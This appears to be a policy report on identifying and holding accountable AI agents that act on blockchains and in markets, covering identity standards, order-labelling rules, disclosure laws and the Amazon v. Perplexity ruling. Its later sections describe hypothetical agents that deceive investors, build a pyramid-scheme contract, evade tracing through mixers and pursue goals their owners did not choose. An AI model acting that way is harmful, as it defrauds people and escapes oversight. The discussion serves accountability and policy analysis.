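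The correction also matters for the study's proposals. The researchers recommend grouping reviewers by shared funding or confirmed identity and capping each group's influence on a score. They also recommend using a median instead of an average, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and making influence more expensive as the stakes rise. A cap per funding group would stop a farm of 80 wallets, but without an exception for exchanges, it would also limit an exchange's thousands of unrelated customers to the combined influence of one reviewer.

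### What counts as one agent

Enforcing a limit per agent requires counting agents, which is difficult because software is easy to copy. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the permission a principal has granted. A company might use one model to run shopping assistants for three customers, where each assistant has its own instructions and runs as 100 simultaneous copies. The company would then have one model, three configured agents and 300 running processes.

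| Unit counted | Number | Requests allowed at 10 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 10 |
| Configured agent | 3 | 30 |
| Running process | 300 | 3,000 |
| Customer | 3 | 30 |

The company can change the number of processes in seconds, and it could split each assistant into ten slightly different versions almost as easily, but neither change creates new customers. This is a reason to set limits per principal. If the goal is to prevent flooding of a service or ensure equal participation in a vote, it doesn't matter how many agents each person uses.

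In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The identifier would work like an aircraft's registration, leading to information about the system. A user could check a safety certificate, an investigator could find out whom to question after an incident, and someone dealing with a faulty system could find out whom to contact to shut it down. They consider identifiers most useful where systems can have large effects, for instance by making financial transactions or contacting people.

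For those purposes, identifying only the principal would not be specific enough. If one of 300 copies receives a corrupted instruction and starts sending money to a stranger, the investigator needs to know which copy, and the operator needs to stop it without stopping the other 299. A sensible system would record the instance for investigations and apply limits to the principal. Instance identifiers could then be free and unlimited, because having more of them would bring no advantage.

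Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, tries to make the agent itself distinct. Suzuki built a small neural network whose 416 weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, come from the agent's private key through a fixed formula. The ledger first stores a fingerprint of the weights. At each later step, the agent signs its new state and proves that it still uses the same weights, and the ledger links that step to the previous one. A single agent is therefore defined by one key, one set of weights and one signed history.

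In a test on a Solana development network, the agent ran for 2.36 days with no rejected step. The ledger rejected a substitute for the agent's network. Agents with different keys behaved differently, and a copy with the same key behaved identically. Anyone who copied the key could run the network elsewhere, but the copies would compete to extend the same history on the ledger.

In its current form, the method would not work for a language model, because a language model's abilities come from training and weights calculated from a key are effectively random. The operator can also still halt or seize the agent. The method does not limit how many agents one person can create, since anyone can generate a thousand keys and get a thousand distinct agents. It can show that an agent is the same one as yesterday, but not that two agents have different operators.

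A limit per principal would give a company with 5,000 employees the same quota as a person with a hobby project, which suits a vote but not a paid search service. Exa avoids this by limiting only free searches and letting anybody buy more. An operator can also register several companies or rent several people's credentials, so the limit is only as strong as the check on who counts as a separate principal. Enforcing the limit requires somebody to know which agents belong to the same principal, which exposes connections that honest people may want to keep private.

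### Standards in 2026

No single standard yet connects a running agent to a permission and that permission to an accountable person. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the main candidates and found that methods for proving which software is making a request are the most mature, and that chains of permission remain an unsolved problem.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Which running program is making a request | What the program may do |
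| OAuth 2.0 | Permission passed from a user to one program | Chains of several agents |
| A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents | Finding agents and checking that their descriptions are intact | Permission and consent |
| Web Bot Auth | Recognising the same automated visitor again | Human users and delegation |
| ERC-8004 | Listing agents and collecting ratings | Proof that a rating follows a real transaction |

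Much of this work is at an early stage. On 1 September 2026, Web Bot Auth became a working-group document at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols (document history in IETF, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, 2026). The current draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Xia and colleagues counted 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents, only two of which had reached final status. They note that a draft can already be in wide use, as ERC-8004 is.

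Other groups are trying to cover identity and delegation together. In March 2026, the identity company Vouched donated a framework for agents to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF). The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* announces the framework's new name, Know Your Agent Operating System, and an intention to make it work with many agent protocols.

Until such work is finished, one agent may use a different key for each system, and a seller has to confirm that the keys belong to the same agent. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* describes a partial remedy, ERC-8128, under which an agent signs its web requests with an Ethereum key. A site could then match a visitor to a registered agent and to payments made with the same key. The site could still find a person who answers for that agent only through a bank, a company register or another issuer that has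 tied a name to the key.

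## Choosing evidence for rules and enforcement

Tying a name to an agent's key reduces privacy, so anyone who writes or enforces a rule should start from the rule's purpose. Some purposes require a name, while others require only evidence that nobody is taking part twice.

### Five purposes and what each one needs

A project that gives each person an equal share of tokens or votes has to know whether a unique person is behind each account. It doesn't matter whether that person clicks or lets an agent do it. A personhood credential from a single issuer is the most direct evidence, and shared funding among accounts can reveal some rented credentials. The tolerable error depends on what the project is distributing. An operator that rents 2 percent of the credentials in an airdrop gets about 2 percent of the tokens, but one that rents 200 of the 10,000 credentials in a vote, also 2 percent, can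 reverse any result that would otherwise have had a margin of less than 200.

To detect trading that misleads others, such as wash trading, market supervisors need to know whether several accounts have one operator, and then who that operator is. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) gives this as a reason for recording clients' identities, since a client may work through several investment firms. On a ledger, supervisors have to rely instead on funding links and similar behavior across accounts. A flag that is right one time in ten is still useful here, as long as an analyst checks each case before anyone accuses the owner.

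A company that uses an AI agent to deal with customers knows that a machine is answering, so a notice from the company is a more reliable way to inform customers than any detector. The company has little excuse for a missing or inaccurate notice. A regulator who suspects that a notice is missing can make test purchases and demand server logs, and should be nearly certain before imposing a fine.

After a theft or an accident, an investigator wants to find somebody who can explain what happened, return the money or appear in court. Behavior can point to an account but can't identify who is behind it, so the investigator depends on exchange records, signed delegations and the logs of whoever ran the agent. Early leads can be wrong as long as the investigator checks each one, but the final identification has to be correct.

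Stopping a harmful agent requires knowing which accounts it uses and who can block them or switch off its server, but it may not require a name. Because speed matters, acting on weak evidence can be sensible if the step is reversible. Suppose an account holds 10,000 dollars that may be stolen, and a two-day freeze would cost an innocent owner 200 dollars. Comparing the expected harm of each error shows that a freeze is worthwhile if the chance of theft exceeds 200 / 10,200, or about 2 percent. If the owner needs the money to save a loan's collateral worth 3,000 dollars, the threshold rises to 3,000 / 13,000, or about 23 percent. Confiscation requires much stronger evidence because it would cost an innocent owner the full 10,000 dollars.

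| Purpose | Question to answer | Evidence that can answer it | Tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share per person | Is there a unique person behind it? | Personhood credential from one issuer, with a check for linked accounts | Some for a small payout; for a vote, fewer false participants than the likely margin |
| Market surveillance | Does one operator run several accounts, and who answers for them? | Declared identifiers; on a ledger, funding links and similar behavior | Many false leads, if someone checks them before accusing anybody |
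| Telling customers they face a machine | Does an AI model choose the replies? | The company's own notice, checked against its logs | Almost none |
| Tracing an incident | Who answers for it? | Exchange records, delegations, the agent's logs | Some false leads, but almost no error in the final name |
| Stopping an agent that does harm | Which accounts does it use, and who can halt it? | Money trail, server records, a token issuer's power to freeze | More for a short freeze than for confiscation |

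Only one of these purposes depends on whether an AI model is making the choices, and there the company already knows the answer.

### Orders that traders must label

Since June 2011, CME Group, which runs large futures exchanges in the United States, has required every order on its electronic platform, Globex, to be labeled manual or automated. Its exchanges therefore don't have to guess which orders come from software. CME Group added the requirement to its rulebook in October 2012 (CME Group, *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)*, 2012). Each order also carries an operator ID, a code for the person or team responsible for it.

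Under CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020), an order is manual if a person enters it directly, typically with a keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and the system sends all of it at once. If a person enters the order but software controls how it is sent to the market, the order is automated.

European rules use a slightly different test. MiFID II, the European Union's main law on trading financial instruments, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that a trader's approval does not change the classification if an algorithm has already set one of those parameters. The briefing isn't binding, but national supervisors are likely to follow it.

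| Arrangement | CME Group | ESMA |
|---|---|---|
| A person types an order and the system sends it whole | Manual | Not algorithmic |
| A person types an order and software splits it into smaller ones | Automated | Algorithmic |
| Software points out an opportunity, and a person writes and sends the order | Manual | Not algorithmic |
| Software drafts the order and a person approves it | Unclear | Algorithmic |

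The last row describes the agent that drafts a weekly swap for its owner to confirm on a hardware device. Under ESMA's test, the swap would be algorithmic even if the owner rejected half of the drafts. CME Group counts any computer-generated order as automated, but it also defines automated entry as happening "without human intervention", so whether the swap is automated under its rules is debatable.

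A supervisor learns little from a label that only marks an order as algorithmic, because ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as an exception. Identifiers for the particular algorithms and people involved are more useful. Under the part of MiFID II headed *Regulated Markets*, a trading venue must be able to identify the orders that algorithms generate, the different algorithms used, and the people who initiated the orders. The European Commission's regulation also requires the venue to record the client for whom a member submitted the order, and the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and for its execution.

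On Globex, the operator ID must belong to whoever is watching the software at that moment, even if somebody else launched it. CME Group's *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020) applies this rule to a system that runs through several shifts. If three teams take turns, each has its own ID, and the person who pays for the system can't appear as head trader on all three unless they are actually present. A team member who has to type an order by hand must switch to a personal ID. One person may run any number of automated systems but must be able to show that they can monitor all of them effectively whenever the systems are running.

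One person may also hold several operator IDs. An airdrop has to prevent this, but the exchange tolerates it because it can find out that the IDs belong to the same person.

### Why traders label their orders honestly

An exchange can enforce these rules because every order reaches it through a firm it knows. A clearing member, which guarantees its customers' trades, must immediately tell the exchange who is behind an operator ID when asked, and must keep the records for at least five years. If the order came through another firm's pooled account, the clearing member must be able to get the name or make that firm supply it. The exchange also requires a log of every message, with timestamps that are accurate to at least a thousandth of a second and that the person entering the order can't alter.

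Firms that mislabel orders may be fined. CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2023) records a $10,000 fine against the broker Interactive Brokers for incorrect manual indicators in the first three months of 2023. The broker had also used one operator ID for several individuals and a team ID across shifts, and had failed to show that it could monitor an automated system at all times. *CME Fines Grand International Futures $500,000 for ID Rule Violations* (Shome, 2022) reports a larger penalty for breaches of the identification rules that lasted more than a year. A $10,000 fine is trivial to a large broker, so most firms presumably comply to keep their access to the market.

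In the early years, identified operator IDs covered only part of trading volume, about 75 percent according to CME Group's 2012 slides for the US futures regulator. The remaining traders may still have been traceable, because the exchange requires only some groups to register their IDs and the clearing member may know the person.

These markets have labels from people who knew whether an order was manual and risked a penalty for lying, which detection researchers on Ethereum lack. In these markets, a detector is useful for auditing the labels. If an account sends 200 orders in one second, all marked as manual, the exchange can ask the clearing member for an explanation, and a mistaken suspicion leads only to a few phone calls.

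ESMA also holds investment firms fully responsible for the algorithms they buy or outsource, and expects them to be able to suspend those algorithms without the supplier's consent. A firm that lets clients send orders directly through its systems must apply its own limits to those orders, and clients must not be able to change those limits. ESMA says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, which would matter for an agent whose supplier replaces the model every few months.

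### What an open ledger lacks

If Ethereum required senders to label every transaction "manual" or "automated", honest operators would label theirs correctly, but an operator with fifty Sybil accounts would write "manual" in all of them. Nobody could check the label, find the operator's clearing member or impose a fine. Even if everyone agreed to ignore one of the accounts, the operator could replace it for free.

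Gong traces the difference to onboarding. In conventional finance, somebody has to open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks, and settle who is liable before software can become a trading partner. In decentralized finance, a software-controlled address can use a lending or trading contract immediately.

Some businesses that serve the ledger's users do know their customers. A centralized exchange could require customers to label orders that come from an agent, and a company that hosts wallets for agents could be responsible for them, much as a broker is for clients with direct access. These rules would cover agents whose owners choose to use those services, but not an agent that holds its own key and trades only through contracts.

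### Laws that require disclosure of AI

Disclosure laws mostly protect people who are talking to a machine. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Its transparency duties apply from August 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues.

The Article 50 duty to inform people fits a chatbot better than a trading account. ESMA notes that AI used in algorithmic trading may fall under it, depending on whether its makers intend it to interact directly with people. The duty probably doesn't apply to an agent that only swaps tokens through a contract or deals with other agents, because there is no person to inform. It probably does apply if the agent also sends people messages urging them to buy the token.

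Otsuka and colleagues found no federal law on AI identity in the United States, but some states have disclosure laws. California's 2018 law forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an online account where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. An account with 500 hand-signed transactions and one scripted transaction would be a bot in Niedermayer and colleagues' study but not under this law. Utah's 2024 law requires most businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI only if the customer asks.

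These duties vary by country. Otsuka and colleagues list labelling rules for AI-generated content in China and a Japanese law without binding obligations, and they warn that an agent could comply with the European rules and still break the Chinese ones. All of the binding rules also depend on identifying the responsible company, so an anonymous operator who ignores them risks little more than one who breaks the rules of an airdrop.

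### Amazon and the agent that did not identify itself

Article 50 doesn't require an agent to identify itself to a website, because a website is not a person. Amazon tried to use computer-crime law to keep out the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. According to Mondaq, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get around technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that threatened its advertising.

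On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, by continuing to access the systems after Amazon told it to stop. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

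On 4 August, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction against Perplexity's shopping assistant in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Judge Smith, 2026). To win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorization and caused a loss of at least 5,000 dollars within a year. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Amazon had shown the loss but not the access. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and wrote that it is "the user who ‘accessed’ Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

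Comet's design was important to this conclusion. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests Amazon's pages from there. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The facts would be different for an agent that browsed from its provider's data centre, and the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the facts before it.

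The Ninth Circuit judged only whether Amazon was likely to win its case against Perplexity and sent the case back to the lower court, so Amazon has not lost the whole case. The Ninth Circuit left that ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon can still forbid agents in its terms of service. To enforce such a ban, it would have to detect which customers use agents, and an ordinary customer flagged by mistake could lose their account.

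The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* recounts that the institute, a free-speech organisation, and the ACLU, a civil-liberties group, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. The ruling removes a threat that might have pushed agents to identify themselves, but it also makes clear who is acting. If the user accesses the site, the user is the obvious person to ask when something goes wrong there.

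### From an account to a person: an invented case

Suppose an account on a messaging app, posing as a financial adviser, persuades 60 people on a Monday morning to send 1,500 USDC each to one Ethereum account. By noon, the Ethereum account has sent 40,000 of the 90,000 USDC to a deposit address at a centralized exchange and 30,000 to a second account, where it remains. It has swapped the other 20,000 for ether and put that into a mixer, a service that pools many users' deposits so that outsiders can't match them with later withdrawals.

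1. An investigator follows the money on the ledger. Within an hour, she has the addresses and amounts. She also finds that the first account originally got its money for fees from the payout wallet of a second exchange. She has no names yet, and can't be sure that the same person controls the account holding the 30,000.
2. She asks the stablecoin's issuer to freeze the 30,000. The issuer adds the address to a list in the token's contract, and the contract then refuses to move those tokens. This doesn't require the owner's name. The issuer has no power over the ether.
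3. The police ask both exchanges for records. The first exchange knows which customer owns the deposit address, and the second knows who made the withdrawal that paid for the fees. Both name the same man, Daniel. The first exchange also blocks his balance, which still contains the 40,000.
4. A court orders the exchange to keep the balance blocked, and orders Daniel to hand over his records and switch off any software that he is running.
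5. Daniel says he told a hosted AI agent to find investors and never told it to lie. The hosting company's logs show his instructions, the agent's messages and any text from outsiders that might have misled it.

The victims could recover up to 70,000 USDC, or 78 percent of their loss. They would probably have recovered less if they had waited. Software making one transfer per block could pass money through 300 accounts in an hour, and Daniel could have emptied his exchange account by the evening.

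The investigator didn't need to know that an AI agent had written the messages until the last step, when that fact affected how much blame Daniel deserved. Each step of the investigation can also fail.

| Step | What it supplies | Where the trail can end |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger trail | Addresses, amounts and times | A mixer, or a ledger that hides transfers |
| Issuer's freeze | Tokens that can't move | The owner has already moved them or swapped them for ether |
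| Exchange records | A customer's name | An exchange that checks nobody or ignores requests, or a customer who sold a verified account |
| Court order | Documents, blocked balances, an order to stop | An unknown or distant operator, or a server nobody can switch off |
| Agent's logs | Who instructed the agent and how | A model on the operator's own computer, with its logs deleted |

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, expect some agents to learn such evasions or be instructed to use them. Exchanges and other places where people convert tokens into money are the main points of control, but a criminal can choose one in a country with weak rules. As more businesses accept stablecoins directly, a criminal may not need an exchange. If an agent paid for its own servers in stablecoins, only the issuer could block its money.

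Switching off an agent may not end the harm it causes. Marino and Juels imagine an agent whose owner tells it to increase its holdings however it sees fit. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can normally delete the contract, so it could keep taking victims' money after the agent was shut down. They suggest investigating emergency stops for contracts that agents create, and wallets that require a second signature from a person.

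Linking an agent to a named person doesn't settle who is liable for the harm it causes. In *Where AI meets blockchain*, Wu (2026) writes that existing regulation can assign responsibility if a company deployed the agent, but that responsibility is unresolved when the developers are anonymous and use decentralised infrastructure. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. A court would have to rely on general rules about fraud, negligence and contracts, and ask whether Daniel should have supervised the agent or the hosting company should have prevented such messages.

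Sometimes the person responsible for the agent is also the victim. Marino and Juels mention an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tipped somebody $450,000 worth of tokens instead of the intended $100. Identifying the account's owner would have helped nobody, since the owner had lost the money and the ledger could not reverse the payment.

### Whether agents should have to be visible

Marino and Juels want wallets and exchanges to monitor accounts known to belong to AI agents, and to search the rest of the ledger for signs of other agents. They argue that while accounts are pseudonymous, nobody can tell how much harm agents cause, so nobody can judge how strong the response should be. Wu likewise warns that policymakers have to regulate this area before they can measure it.

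Monitoring declared accounts is feasible, but the operators who declare their agents are probably the least likely to misuse them. A search for undeclared agents would mostly flag ordinary scripts, so it would be a poor basis for freezing accounts. It could still help measure the problem if researchers also recruited operators to disclose their accounts. Marino and Juels accept that controls must be limited if ledger users are to support them.

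Defenders of anonymous transactions can point out that a ledger is public and permanent, so once a name is attached to an account, anybody can read the owner's income, donations and purchases back to the first transaction. Marino and Juels quote a description of the technology's original aim as a "challenge to the power of states over the finances of individuals". Buterin worries that a government could force people to reveal their secrets, and a list of account owners would be an obvious thing for it to demand.

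Futures markets suggest a compromise. Traders on CME Group's Globex platform can't see each other's operator IDs, but the exchange can obtain the name behind each one. A ledger could work similarly if exchanges or credential issuers held the names and released them only on a court's order. However, CME Group knows which courts and regulators it answers to, whereas a ledger has users in nearly every country, so whoever held the names would have to decide which governments to obey. A less intrusive rule would require people to identify themselves only for certain activities. Somebody could pay a friend anonymously but would have to give a name that strangers could check when asking them for deposits, in person or through an agent.

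A third view is that the law should judge what an account does, whoever or whatever controls it. Fraud harms its victims equally whether a person, a script or a model writes the messages. Marino and Juels discuss a similar objection to their own argument, that AI agents are a new way to carry out familiar blockchain harms. They answer that AI agents can operate on a much larger scale, make mistakes, pursue goals their owners didn't choose, and acquire dangerous abilities along the way.

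That answer justifies different precautions, such as spending limits and emergency stops, more than it justifies a different definition of fraud. Under ESMA's existing approach, the same market abuse rules apply to everyone, and firms that use algorithms must also install blocks that traders can't override.

Judging conduct alone is difficult when the offence depends on intent. In the pyramid-scheme example, the owner asked for growth and may never have thought of fraud, while the agent is not a legal person and can't be guilty. If the law required proof that somebody intended to deceive, both might escape liability. Gong suggests asking whether every important step stayed within the principal's mandate. That test works for Ana's train tickets, but an instruction to make money "however it sees fit" sets no limits for the agent to exceed. A court could instead treat giving such an instruction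 as negligence by the owner.
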